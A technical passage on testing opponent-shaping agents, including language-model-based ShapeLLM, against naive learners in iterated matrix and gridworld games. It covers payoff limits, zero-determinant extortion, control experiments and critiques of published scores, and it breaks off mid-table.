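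Garcia Segura and colleagues had a better reason for one of their adjustments. In matching pennies, they cut the learning rate to a tenth because pairs of naive learners settled on predictable moves instead of playing at random. They based this change only on how the learners behaved with each other, as in step 1 of the procedure. However, they also tuned the shaping agent's settings separately for different games and starting policies, which someone facing an unknown learner could not do.

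### Testing a trained pair

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each shaping agent in 100 games with its training partner. How much this differs from testing with a new learner depends on what happened to the partner between trials. Khan and colleagues' algorithm draws a new co-player at the start of every trial. In ShapeLLM, as described, both players receive their initial policies at the beginning of training, and the stated training procedure has no step that resets the learner at the start of a trial.

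The learner thus appears to carry its parameters from one trial into the next. The results also suggest this, because learners that at first cooperated about a quarter of the time cooperated in nearly every round by the final test. That would be a large change for a language model after only five small updates.

If so, each shaping agent trained on a single long learning history. Late in training, the learner already cooperated, so the agent could practise exploiting it without having to teach it to cooperate again. With a new learner for each trial, the agent would have had to remain able to both teach and exploit.

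The worked example shows how large the difference in scores can be. A shaping agent that always defects (c = 0) scores 0, the highest possible payoff, against a trained partner that always cooperates and no longer updates. If the partner keeps learning at a rate of 0.1, it stops cooperating after ten episodes, and the shaping agent averages −1.89 over 100 episodes. Against a new learner that starts at p = 0.5, the agent averages −1.97, hardly better than mutual defection.

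The ShapeLLM agents may have been close to this case. In the prisoner's dilemma they averaged 3.96 points per round out of a possible 4, so they cooperated in about 4% of rounds. With these payoffs, a learner following the exact gradient keeps cooperating only if the other agent returns its cooperation more than a third of the time. The small steps and training penalty could delay the language model's return to defection. The shaping agent might also cooperate more if it detected the change. Only a test in which the learner keeps updating could show what would happen.

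The existing agents would suit such a test. A tester could freeze each shaping agent, pair it with an untrained copy of gemma-2-2b-it and let the copy learn for at least one full trial. Five updates may be too few to change a language model much, so the tester should also run a longer trial with about as many updates as the original partner received.

### Recording and repeating the trials

Testers should keep the payoffs for every episode because papers summarise trials in different ways. Lu and colleagues report averages over the trial, which reflect the reward lost while teaching the learner, whereas Khan and colleagues report the reward after it has converged. In the 100-episode example that starts from full defection, c = 0.7 averages −0.87 over the trial and earns −0.70 in the final episode. Testers can also use this record to check whether the learner's behaviour is still changing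 when the trial ends.

Testing one shaping agent against twenty naive learners shows how reliably that agent works. To find out whether the training method would produce another agent as good, the tester must train several agents from different random seeds. Meulemans and colleagues chose their training settings using three seeds and then reported results from five new ones, so a lucky run during tuning could not count as a result.

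It also helps to publish the score from every run. For M-FOS in the gridworld prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues report a mean of 15.49 with a standard deviation of 1.28 over 100 seeds, and elsewhere a median of 10.47. The mean and median of the same scores cannot differ by more than one standard deviation, so either the two figures come from different runs or the spread is mislabeled. Readers would need the individual scores to tell which.

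## Reading the scores against reference payoffs

A shaping agent's average payoff alone doesn't show how a game was played. On a scale where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 0 while a lone cooperator gets −3, the agent can average −1 in different ways. It does so if both players always cooperate, or if it always defects and the learner cooperates in half the rounds. The learner averages −1 in the first case and −2.5 in the second, so testers should report both players' payoffs.

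With both averages, a reader can also work out how often each player cooperated. If the learner cooperates in a share p of the rounds and the shaping agent in a share q, the learner averages −2 − p + 2q and the shaping agent −2 − q + 2p. Solving for the learner's share gives

p = (2 × shaping agent's payoff + learner's payoff + 6) / 3

and swapping the two payoffs gives q. On the 3/1/4/0 scale, p is three times the shaping agent's payoff plus the learner's, minus 4, all divided by 8. The method fails on the 3/1/5/0 scale, where defecting gains two points against a cooperator but only one against a defector.

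### The reference points

Mutual defection is the natural baseline in the prisoner's dilemma because independent learners end there. Mutual cooperation gives the highest joint payoff on all the scales in use, so a shaping agent that scores above the mutual cooperation payoff must be gaining some of its score at the learner's expense.

A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, this equals the mutual-defection payoff. A player that always defects gets at least −2 a round, and it can't guarantee more because its co-player may also always defect. In other games, the security level can differ from the mutual-defection payoff. In the version of Chicken that Garcia Segura and colleagues use, mutual defection is a crash in which each player loses 5 points, but a player that always swerves gets at least 1.

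The last reference point is the most a shaping agent can get while its co-player still receives its security level. Suppose the learner always cooperates. The shaping agent cooperates in a share x of the rounds and defects in the rest, so the learner averages

−1 × x − 3 × (1 − x) = −3 + 2x

This is at least −2 only if x is at least 0.5. The shaping agent averages −x, so its best result is −0.5.

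No other mixture of outcomes does better. Twice the shaping agent's payoff plus the learner's payoff is −3 in every round when the learner cooperates and −6 when it defects, so the average of this sum cannot exceed −3. If the learner averages at least −2, the shaping agent can therefore average at most −0.5. This limit depends only on the payoffs, so it applies to any pair of strategies and to averages over an episode or a whole trial.

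Write R for the mutual-cooperation payoff, P for mutual defection, T for the lone defector and S for the lone cooperator. The limit is then

T − (T − R)(P − S) / (R − S)

The payoff matrix in Garcia Segura and colleagues' appendix has R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, which gives 4 − 1/3, or about 3.67.

In practice, a shaping agent has to score slightly below the limit to keep a learner that follows its own incentives, as the extortionist in the worked example did with its score of −0.51.

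### Zero-determinant extortion

A fixed strategy can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called such strategies zero-determinant.

Zero-determinant strategies get their name from their derivation. A strategy that remembers one round consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. When two such strategies meet, any weighted sum of the players' long-run payoffs, plus a constant, equals one determinant divided by another. One column of the numerator depends only on the first player's four probabilities. Another contains the weighted payoffs, plus the constant, for each of the four outcomes. If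 the first player chooses probabilities that make these two columns match, the numerator is zero, so the weighted sum plus the constant is also zero, whatever strategy the second player uses.

For extortion, the first player chooses the weights so that

extortioner's payoff − P = χ × (co-player's payoff − P)

where χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the extortioner gains three points above mutual defection for every point its co-player gains. On the 3/1/5/0 scale, Press and Dyson give a strategy that does this. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated and 7/26 after it alone defected, and never after mutual defection. Its results against three simple co-players are:

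| Co-player | Extortioner's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Gains above mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Cooperates at random in half the rounds | 2.56 | 1.52 | 1.56 and 0.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 and 0.91 |

The co-player does best by cooperating fully, although most of the gain then goes to the extortioner. Neither a longer memory nor changing strategy during play helps it escape the relation. Press and Dyson also simulated co-players that, like naive learners, repeatedly take a small step towards a higher payoff for themselves. With an extortion factor of 5, all ten runs they show reached the maximum payoffs, 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the co-player, but they had no proof that this always happens.

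As χ grows, the extortioner's best payoff rises towards 13/3, or about 4.33, which is the limit for this scale. The co-player's payoff falls towards 1, and its incentive to cooperate disappears. The reference payoffs for the scales in the main studies are as follows, with extortion scores for a co-player that always cooperates and the extortioner's payoff first:

| Payoff scale | Security level | Mutual cooperation | Extortion, χ = 3 | Extortion, χ = 10 | Limit |
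|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/−2/0/−3 | −2 | −1 | −0.71, −1.57 | −0.57, −1.86 | −0.5 |
| 1/0/2/−1 | 0 | 1 | 1.29, 0.43 | 1.43, 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 3/1/4/0 | 1 | 3 | 3.40, 1.80 | 3.58, 1.26 | 3.67 |
| 3/1/5/0 | 1 | 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 4.13, 1.31 | 4.33 |

An extortioner can score between the mutual cooperation payoff and the limit, with the learner above its security level, without changing its strategy while the learner adapts. Such a score therefore doesn't show that the shaping agent responded to the learner's progress.

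### Published scores in the prisoner's dilemma

The next table gives scores against naive learners, with cooperation rates calculated using the formulas at the start of this section. Khan and colleagues round payoffs to one decimal, so the rates for their three results could be off by about five percentage points.

| Agent and source | Shaping agent's payoff | Learner's payoff | Shaping agent cooperates | Learner cooperates |
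|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper, Khan and colleagues | −0.1 | −2.8 | 10% | 100% |
| M-FOS, Khan and colleagues | −0.6 | −2.3 | 27% | 83% |
| Good Shepherd, Khan and colleagues | −1.0 | −1.3 | 80% | 90% |
| M-FOS with PPO, Lu and colleagues | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |
| M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, Lu and colleagues | −0.75 | −1.69 | 63% | 94% |
| ShapeLLM, Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3–4% | 100% |
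| ShapeLLM, payoffs shown as a table | 3.50 | 0.53 | 14% | 88% |
| ShapeLLM, actions in reverse order | 3.99 | 0.02 | 1% | 100% |

Shaper's −0.1 is well above the limit of −0.5, and ShapeLLM's 3.96 is above its limit of 3.67. In both cases the learner earned less than it would have by always defecting. The Shaper learner averaged −2.8, but constant defection would have earned it at least −2.

A shaping agent can also score below the limit when the learner earns less than its security level. When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewrote the prompt to show the payoffs in a table, ShapeLLM averaged 3.50, which an extortioner could reach, but the learner averaged 0.53, about half its security level. The limit is a useful check when a paper reports only the shaping agent's score. If both scores are available, comparing the learner's payoff with its security level is simpler.

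By that comparison, only the Good Shepherd and the M-FOS agent trained with a genetic algorithm left the learner better off than under mutual defection. That M-FOS agent's result corresponds to an extortion factor of about 4. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two algorithms, and their main table reports the better score for M-FOS, −0.51. The choice of training algorithm determined whether the learner ended above or below its security level.

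The papers differ in how they explain these scores. Lu and colleagues point out that the naive learner's score of −2.14 is lower than extortion could push a co-player's. They attribute this to the learner's gradient updates, which don't reach the best reply in a single step. In the trial they illustrate, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperative enough, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and defection, and the learner oscillates.

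Garcia Segura and colleagues write that the shaping agent's 3.96 is more than any zero-determinant extortion or tit-for-tat strategy could get, and that the learner's 0.10 is below the payoff for mutual defection. They treat the result as successful shaping. During training, the shaping agent first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady, then slowly reduced it to almost nothing.

Khan and colleagues describe the policies of all their shaping methods as extortion-like and write that Shaper can shape co-players to "exploitative equilibria". Neither description fits the co-player's score of −2.8, which is below its security level. Extortion leaves the co-player at or above that level, and so does any equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no player can gain by switching strategies.

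Scores beyond the limit therefore have two causes. The shaping agent got the learner to cooperate and exploited it, and the learner failed to find or keep its best reply. The published averages do not show how much each contributed.

### How a learner can end below its security level

The explanations below are inferences from the published settings, except for the one that Lu and colleagues give. More than one may apply to the same result.

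The learner may be too slow for an opponent that keeps changing. After each episode it moves towards a better reply to the policy it has just played against, but by then the shaping agent has switched to another. Lu and colleagues give this explanation for M-FOS. Their learner uses exact gradients, so sampling noise cannot be the reason.

A learner may also stop exploring. If the one-parameter learner from the worked example adjusts its log-odds of cooperating with a learning rate of 1, and the other player always defects, it needs about 13 episodes to fall from p = 0.9 to 0.5. From p = 0.999, it needs about 1,000 because its steps are much smaller there. A shaping agent that has made a learner cooperate almost always can therefore defect for the rest of a 100-episode trial, averaging a payoff close to 0 over those episodes.

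This could have happened to Shaper's co-player. Khan and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 1, so each gradient step could change a log-odds by about 1. The learner took eight steps per episode, so it could have gone from p = 0.5 to above 0.999 in one episode. At p = 0.999, a batch of 10,000 moves contains about ten defections, which gives the learner little evidence that defection raises its payoff. However, the learner also received a small bonus for keeping its policy random, which would work against this effect.

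The language-model experiments give more direct evidence of lost exploration. When Garcia Segura and colleagues reversed the order of the actions in the prompt, both players began by cooperating in 99% of rounds, and in some runs their policies never changed. The experimenters had to add a temporary exploration bonus, which their main experiments lacked. The learner in those main experiments also ended up cooperating in nearly every round, so it too had little chance to discover that defection gave a higher payoff.

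A learner can get stuck even when its gradient is accurate. Suppose a shaping agent cooperates in a random 10% of rounds until the learner first defects, and then defects for the rest of a 100-round episode. A learner that always cooperates averages −2.8 per round. If it defects once and goes back to cooperating, it gains one point in that round but loses 0.2 in each later round, or about 10 points over the 50 or so rounds that remain on average. Small steps towards more defection therefore lower its return, even though constant defection would raise its average to about −2.

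The trial may also have ended before the learner could recover. Khan and colleagues report payoffs after convergence, but a payoff can stay flat for many episodes while a learner's log-odds slowly move back to a range where its behaviour changes.

### Continuing the learner's training

To separate these explanations, a tester can continue the learner's training against the frozen shaping agent:

1. At the end of a normal trial, freeze the shaping agent's parameters and save the contents of its memory.
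2. Let the learner continue with the same update rule for at least ten times the length of the trial. Restore the saved memory at the start of every episode, so that the learner always meets the same policy.
3. Repeat the run from the same point, but let the shaping agent's memory carry on from episode to episode.
4. If the learner stays below its security level in step 2, restart it with a 50% chance of cooperating, or give it a bonus for exploration.

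If the learner recovers in step 2 but not in step 3, the shaping agent depends on changing its policy faster than the learner can follow. It would then have a lasting ability to exploit this kind of learner. If the learner recovers in both steps, the original trial was too short and the published score was temporary. If the learner recovers only in step 4, it had stopped exploring or was stuck at a local optimum. The score then depends partly on the learner's settings, and the shaping agent might not achieve it against another naive learner.

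None of the three papers reports this check for the matrix prisoner's dilemma. Khan and colleagues ran their longer trials only in the gridworlds. Garcia Segura and colleagues extended their final test from 20 rounds per episode to 50 and 100, and the scores hardly changed (3.97 and 0.09). This shows that the two policies behave the same way in longer games, but the longer episodes do not give the learner more updates.

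The closest published test uses Lu and colleagues' look-ahead learner, which computes its best reply before each episode and so should never end far below −2. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 against it, and the players' payoffs lay almost on a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under extortion. An extortion factor of 3 gives the same −0.71 if the co-player always cooperates. The drop from −0.51 against the naive learner to −0.71 is only a rough estimate of what M-FOS gained from that learner's slowness, because the experimenters trained M-FOS separately for each opponent.

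### Matching pennies and Chicken

In matching pennies, the security level and the limit are both 0, the payoff from random play. Any positive score for a shaping agent therefore means the learner scored below its security level.

Khan and colleagues report scores of 0.9 for Shaper, 0.8 for M-FOS and 0.0 for the Good Shepherd. The Good Shepherd remembers only the previous round, and they explain that a learner can always respond to such an agent by switching to random play. M-FOS scored only 0.20 in earlier experiments by Lu and colleagues, where it kept the learner's policy moving in a cycle and stayed one step ahead. Such scores are poor evidence of how an agent would perform against opponents that can randomise.

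ShapeLLM averaged 0.99, with heads-heads and tails-tails equally common. The learner's moves were evenly split overall but almost perfectly predictable. A tester who recorded only its share of heads would have concluded that it was playing at random. The learner may have followed a pattern within each game, or settled on heads in some games and tails in others.

In Chicken, the same study found that two naive learners averaged 2.00 each, because every run ended with one player swerving and the other driving straight, for payoffs of 1 and 3. With ShapeLLM, the shaping agent averaged 2.98 and the learner 1.01. The learner is at its security level, and swerving is its best reply to a player that drives straight. Further training should not change its play, so this score is more likely to last than the one in the prisoner's dilemma. Lu and colleagues report a similar result in Chicken, with 0.97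 for M-FOS and −1.03 for the learner, whose security level is −1. The small shortfall corresponds to crashes in about 3 rounds in 10,000, at 100 points each.

### Games in which both players gain

The joint payoff can rise while the learner's payoff falls. In the matrix prisoner's dilemma, Shaper and its co-player together averaged −2.9, compared with −4 for two naive learners, but the learner's payoff fell by 0.8. To claim that shaping helped both players, a tester has to compare each player's payoff with its own baseline.

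The gridworld version, IPD in the Matrix, passes that test. Khan and colleagues report these payoffs per episode:

| Pair | Shaping agent | Naive learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper and naive learner | 22.44 | 21.49 | 43.93 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 15.49 | 23.88 | 39.37 |
| Good Shepherd and naive learner | 16.16 | 24.35 | 40.51 |
| Two naive learners | 5.56 | 5.56 | 11.12 |

All three shaping agents and their co-players did much better than two naive learners playing each other. Shaper had the highest payoff and the highest combined payoff with its co-player, but its co-player did slightly worse than those of the other two agents. M-FOS and the Good Shepherd earned less than the learners they were meant to shape, so their results look more like generosity than extortion.

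The medians support the comparison between Shaper (22.29 and 21.99) and two naive learners (6.03 and 5.07). The figure for the Good Shepherd's co-player is doubtful because its mean (24.35, with a standard deviation of 0.83) and its median (6.84) cannot come from the same set of runs.

The limit from the matrix game does not apply in the gridworld. Players there score only when they interact, which requires both to hold a coin. A co-player that never picked one up would prevent every interaction, so the 5.56 that naive learners earn is a baseline but not a security level. The payoff per episode also depends on both how many interactions took place and how cooperative they were. Khan and colleagues found that Shaper collected most of the coins early in the trial, especially the "defect" coins, which left mainly "cooperate" coins for the learner. By the end, about 60% of the learner's coins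 were cooperative, compared with about 10% for independent learners. Shaper had partly changed which moves were available to the learner, which no strategy in the matrix game can do.

In the stag hunt, both players get 4 if they both hunt stag and 1 if they both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, and the naive learners averaged 1.30 each. With ShapeLLM, all runs settled on stag, and both players averaged 3.96.

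This is a clear gain for the learner, which has no reason to give it up because stag is the best reply to stag. But the game is an easy test for a shaping agent. Both players get their highest payoff from the same outcome, so there is nothing to extort. A learner does better with stag when the other player hunts stag in more than half the rounds, so a fixed strategy of always hunting stag would also lead it to choose stag. The same experimenters obtained mutual cooperation in a modified prisoner's dilemma by raising the shaping agent's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, above the 4 it could get by defecting alone. The agent averaged 5.88 and the learner 2.86. The 5.88 includes the added reward, so it is not comparable with the limit of 3.67 for the original game.

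## Ruling out other explanations of a high score

A shaping agent can earn a high score against a naive learner without steering what the learner learns. It may keep the learner from learning at all, predict its moves, or see more of the game. It may also influence the learner only long enough to exploit it just before the trial ends. A tester can't distinguish these cases by payoffs alone, and so needs a control for each.

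### Starving the learner of reward

If a more skilled player takes every reward first, a naive learner's actions don't affect its return, so its updates are mostly noise. Its policy stays close to where it started while the other player scores without competition.

Khan and colleagues encountered this problem in the Coin Game. Towards the end of training, each new learner faced an agent that had already played the game many times. The agent could suppress the learner's progress just by reaching every coin first. This is easy on the game's small grid, which has nine squares and wraps around at the edges, so no coin is ever more than two moves away.

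Khan and colleagues fixed the problem by replacing the agent's fixed view of the grid with an egocentric one, in which it always sees itself at the centre. This probably helps because a coin one step to the left now looks the same wherever the agent stands, so a new learner doesn't have to learn the right move separately for each square. They counted a learner as competent if it picked up about as many coins as an agent trained against a stationary player. With the egocentric view, new learners learned to collect roughly as many coins as their opponents, which were a trained naive learner and two scripted greedy players.

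They also ran two controls that contain no shaping agent. In the first, two untrained naive learners train together, which shows what the game produces by itself. For the second, they froze one agent from a finished pair and trained a new naive learner against it. The frozen agent has the same head start as a shaping agent, but its training never rewarded it for influencing anyone. The Coin Game scores per episode were:

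| Agent paired with a naive learner | Agent's payoff | Learner's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 | 1.27 |
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 | 1.28 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 3.13 | 2.27 | 5.40 |
| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | 0.94 | −0.23 | 0.71 |
| Trained naive learner, frozen | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Untrained naive learner | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The frozen naive learner scored only 0.70, so ordinary skill and a head start don't explain Shaper's score of 4.63. The median scores are lower than the means, at 3.46 for Shaper and 4.48 for the Good Shepherd. These medians are too far from the means to fit the reported standard deviations, but they are still well above the medians of the two controls, 0.07 and 0.34.

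This control could miss a more effective form of starvation. Shaper's training rewards anything that raises its total payoff over a trial, including keeping beginners away from the coins, so Shaper may be better at this than the frozen learner. Its average payoffs fit that explanation. Suppose an agent takes 4.63 coins per episode, 1.68 of them in the learner's colour, and the learner takes none. The learner loses 2 points for each coin of its colour that the agent takes, so the payoffs would be 4.63 for the agent and about −3.35 for the learner, which match the table.

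The learner's behaviour rules out the possibility that it never reached a coin. Khan and colleagues report that it became competent at picking up coins. They also report that, as the trial went on, the pair spent more time in the situation where Shaper had last taken a coin of the learner's colour and the learner had last taken one of its own colour. Shaper's choices also depended on the learner's. Shaper took a coin of its own colour 15% of the time when neither player had yet taken a coin, but 25% of the time when the learner had begun by taking a coin of the learner's colour.

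When the experimenters extended the trial to 5,000 episodes, the learner's payoff against Shaper fell to −4.84 rather than recovering. A low payoff, even one below the learner's security level, doesn't identify the cause, so the starvation check also has to count what the learner collects.

In the gridworld prisoner's dilemma, Shaper is unlikely to have scored highly by starving its co-player. The frozen naive learner earned 6.33 points per episode, compared with Shaper's 22.44. Shaper's co-player also picked up about 2.0 coins between grid resets, more than the 1.5 that each of two independent learners collected.

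Shaper took most of the "defect" coins, so the learner's cooperative play may partly reflect which coins were left. A tester could check this by freezing the learner's policy at the end of the trial and pairing it with a different co-player that leaves both kinds of coin on the grid. If the learner's share of "cooperate" coins falls from about 60% to about 10%, the share for independent learners, then Shaper restricted the learner's choices without changing its policy much.

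### Games that do not require memory

The Good Shepherd did at least as well as Shaper in the Coin Game, although it has no memory and plays one fixed policy throughout a trial. Such an agent should not be able to punish a player for having just taken its coins. Khan and colleagues traced the result to a flaw in the game. The current positions of players and coins often reveal past moves.

Suppose the blue and orange players reach a blue coin at the same time. Both collect it, and a new blue coin appears on a random square. If it lands where the two players are standing, an agent can infer from this arrangement that orange has just taken a blue coin, which counts as defection, and can retaliate without remembering anything. The same arrangement can otherwise arise only by chance at the start of an episode, with a probability that Khan and colleagues put at 0.12%.

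A high score in the Coin Game can therefore be evidence that an agent exploits learners, but not that it remembers how they have played. The Good Shepherd may well be shaping its co-players without memory. The flaw matters when a developer uses the Coin Game to argue that a method can track a co-player's learning over a long trial.

Larger environments can have the same weakness. Khan and colleagues randomised the coin positions in the gridworld prisoner's dilemma after finding signs that agents didn't need memory when the positions were fixed. Even with randomised positions, the Good Shepherd achieved about 63% of Shaper's gain over two naive learners.

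Matching pennies distinguishes the methods more clearly, because a learner can hold any fixed policy to a score of zero by playing at random, while an agent with memory can keep changing its play as the learner changes. In the gridworld version, Shaper scored 0.14 and M-FOS 0.11, while the Good Shepherd scored 0.00, as it had in the matrix game. The frozen naive learner lost 0.17 per episode to its new opponent.

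A positive score in matching pennies shows that the agent adapts, but it may be adapting only to the learner's current policy. Khan and colleagues tested a version of Shaper whose memory they reset after every episode. They label this version in their results table as lacking "history", but the reset removes what the paper calls "context", the record of earlier episodes. With episodes of two rounds, normal Shaper scored 0.5 and the version with resets scored 0.0. With episodes of 100 rounds, both scored 0.5.

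In a long episode, the agent can work out the learner's current policy from the first few rounds and exploit it in the rest. Against a learner that shows heads 80% of the time, a player who wins when the coins match can earn an average of 0.6 per round by always showing heads. This strategy requires no knowledge of earlier episodes and no plan for the learner's next update.

To measure how much influence adds, a tester can break the link between the agent's moves and the learner's updates:

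1. Start a naive learner and let it play the shaping agent for a full trial.
2. After each episode, update the learner using a separate set of games against another naive learner.
3. Compare the shaping agent's score with its score in the normal test.

The learner's policy still changes between episodes, but the shaping agent no longer affects those changes. Freezing the learner would also remove this influence, but it would stop the learning too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner should drift towards defection, and the shaping agent's score should fall close to the mutual-defection payoff. In matching pennies, any remaining positive score comes from prediction. The difference in score between this test and the normal one is only a rough estimate of the effect of influence, because the learner passes through different policies in each test and some are easier to exploit than others.

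### Seeing more than the learner

Shaping agents usually observe more than the learners they play. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether this extra information, such as ShapeLLM's running count of outcomes, was enough to produce their results.

They trained two language models as naive learners, with the same settings and with updates after every episode. One of them, the enriched player, also received a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. The count went back to zero at the start of the next episode. Over five runs per game, the average payoffs per round were:

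| Game | Enriched player | Ordinary player |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matching pennies | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chicken | 2.60 | 1.38 |
| Chicken, with other action labels for the ordinary player | 1.00 | 3.00 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, the extra information made no visible difference. In Chicken, the player with the extra information got its preferred outcome in four of the five runs, but this advantage could have come from the starting policies. In about 40% of the opening moves, that player already drove straight while the ordinary player swerved.

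Garcia Segura and colleagues checked this by changing the letters for the ordinary player's actions, which changed its initial behaviour. The enriched player now swerved while the other drove straight in 46% of opening moves, and it got its worse equilibrium in every run. Against a learner with the same new labels, a ShapeLLM agent averaged 2.99. The second experiment was needed because the first alone would have suggested that better observations explain the Chicken result. It also shows why testers should swap or vary the starting policies in any game with more than one stable outcome.

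The ablation supports a narrower conclusion than Garcia Segura and colleagues' claim that shaping requires the ability to observe and respond to learning across episodes. Their enriched player had less information than a ShapeLLM agent, whose counts continue from one episode to the next, and it also had a different reward and update schedule. Any of these differences could account for the result.

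A fuller experiment would vary memory and reward separately:

| | Reward for the current episode | Reward for the whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts reset each episode** | The enriched player | Not tested with ShapeLLM |
| **Counts kept for the whole trial** | Not tested with ShapeLLM | The ShapeLLM agent |

All four players should update on the same schedule and with the same learning rate. In the main runs of the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken experiments, the shaping agent's learning rate was a tenth of the learner's, and that difference alone could affect which player gives way. If the player with full counts but episode-level reward behaves like an ordinary learner, its observations alone don't explain the shaping agent's success.

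The version of Shaper with memory resets fills the top-right cell for matching pennies, because training still rewarded it for the whole trial. Memory across episodes was necessary when episodes lasted two rounds but made no difference when they lasted 100, which suggests that the answer depends on episode length.

### Exploitation before the trial ends

An agent that trains on trials of fixed length gains nothing from keeping the learner cooperative past the last episode. It can therefore raise its score by cooperating with the learner at first and exploiting it at the end. Such an agent has influenced the learner, but its final payoffs are higher than it could sustain.

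The agents of Meulemans and colleagues, trained without discounting later rewards, followed this pattern over the 20 episodes of a prisoner's dilemma trial. Their early restraint is good evidence of shaping, because cooperating with a learner lowers an agent's score in the current episode and benefits the agent only if it changes what the learner does later.

In the worked example, defecting at the end raises the average score less in longer trials. Under the two-stage plan (c = 1 for five episodes, then 0.51), with a learner that starts at p = 0.5, the agent earns −0.51 per round in each of the last three episodes. If it defects throughout those episodes instead, it earns 0, −0.2 and −0.4 per round. The total gain is 0.93 whatever the length of the trial, which raises the average over the whole trial by 0.09 in a trial of ten episodes, 0.05 in one of 20 and 0.01 in one of 100.

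Averaging over a long trial hides this effect, while averaging over only the last few episodes exaggerates it. In the example, the last three episodes average −0.2, well above the −0.51 that the agent can sustain.

In very short trials, an agent can spend much of its time exploiting its opponent. With five episodes, an agent that first teaches by playing c = 1 and then defects does best by teaching for three episodes and defecting for two, which gives an average of −1.04. If the trial continued and the agent kept defecting, its average would fall to −1.55 by episode 20.

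Testers can detect final exploitation by plotting both players' payoffs and cooperation rates for every episode. They should plot some individual trials as well as the mean, because averaging blurs a sudden switch if it happens at different times in different trials. They should also run the frozen agent in trials of half, twice and ten times the training length, without giving it any signal of the new length. If it starts defecting at the same episode number each time, it is probably counting episodes. If it switches later against a learner with a lower learning rate, it is responding to the learner's progress.

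Developers can also remove the incentive during training by ending trials at random. Suppose each episode in the worked example has a 5% chance of being the last, so trials average 20 episodes. Once the learner cooperates fully, the agent gains 0.51 by defecting for one episode but loses 0.59 winning the learner back in the next. The trial continues 95% of the time, so on average the agent loses more than it gains by defecting. If an agent trained this way could still exploit the learner, it would have to rely on a pattern that it can repeat.

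Behavioural measures help in games where payoffs are hard to interpret. In CleanUp-lite, the river-cleaning game, a player can "zap" the other, freezing it for five steps. Meulemans and colleagues found that their agents led naive learners to zap less often throughout the trial. The learners did more of the cleaning than the shaping agents, but they also earned more than with agents trained by the other methods. A change that lasts through the trial and leaves the learner better off is hard to attribute to a final round of exploitation.

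### Checklist of controls

| Control | Expected result if the agent is shaping |
|---|---|
| Train two naive learners together | The shaping agent scores clearly more than either learner |
| Freeze a trained naive learner and train a new learner against it | The frozen agent scores much less than the shaping agent |
| Count the coins or other rewards the learner collects | The learner becomes about as competent as it does with an ordinary opponent |
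| Remove the agent's memory of earlier episodes | The score falls, if the claim is that the agent tracks learning across episodes |
| Update the learner on games against someone else | The agent loses most of its advantage |
| Give an ordinary learner the shaping agent's observations, and vary the starting policies | The ordinary learner gains no consistent advantage |
| Extend the trial beyond the training length | The learner's changed behaviour and the agent's advantage both persist |

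## Repeating the test with different naive learners

A shaping agent that succeeds against one naive learner may fail against another that starts from a different policy, learns more slowly or stops learning. A tester can check for this by freezing the agent and changing one property of the learner at a time.

### A learner that stops updating

In the prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues had the co-player update its policy normally for two episodes and then keep the same policy until the end of the trial. The shaping agents had not trained against such a learner. Once the co-player stops updating, its strategy is fixed, so the agent should play the best reply to it.

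The worked example from the first section shows how much this matters. If the learner's probability of cooperating, p, starts at 0.5 and the agent returns all cooperation (c = 1) for two episodes, p rises to 0.7 and stays there. The agent then earns −1.3 per round if it keeps c = 1, −0.96 if it switches to the extortionate c = 0.51, and −0.6 if it always defects.

Shaper averaged −0.8 and the learner −2.0. When the experimenters reset Shaper's memory after every episode, Shaper averaged −1.25 and the learner −1.75. They conclude that an agent needs memory across episodes to notice that the learner has stopped learning. They report that Shaper defected against the frozen learners, so it exploited those that had stopped while cooperating and ended up in mutual defection with those that had stopped while defecting.

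The scores fit only part of that description. By the earlier formulas for the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper cooperated in about 40% of rounds with its full memory and 42% without it, while the learner cooperated in about 80% and 58%. If Shaper had always defected, its score of −0.8 would imply a score of −2.6 for the learner. Shaper's advantage with full memory therefore came from the learner cooperating more, rather than from Shaper defecting more often. Shaper may have taught the learner more in the first two episodes. Some learners may also have stopped learning while playing a conditional strategy such as tit-for-tat, against which cooperation is a good reply. To measure how well the agent adapts, a tester can save the learner's final policy, compute the best reply to it and compare the agent's score with the score of that reply.

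The Good Shepherd, whose policy is fixed for the whole trial, kept playing its shaping policy after the learner stopped.

A tester should also include very slow learners, because an agent may mistake them for learners that have stopped updating and start defecting too soon. At a learning rate of 0.01, two episodes of c = 1 raise p only from 0.5 to 0.52. In an episode of 100 rounds, the observed cooperation rate varies by about five percentage points by chance, so the agent can't yet tell the two kinds of learner apart.

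### Different starting policies

Garcia Segura and colleagues gave ShapeLLM's co-players different initial cooperation rates by changing the action labels. They tried all 325 pairs of capital letters and chose the pairs that produced rates closest to 75%, 50% and 25%. They measured each learner's cooperation rate on five prompts, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The second column below gives the unweighted average over these prompts.

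| Intended cooperation rate | Average over the five prompts | Shaping agent's payoff | Learner's payoff | Shaping agent's clipping range |
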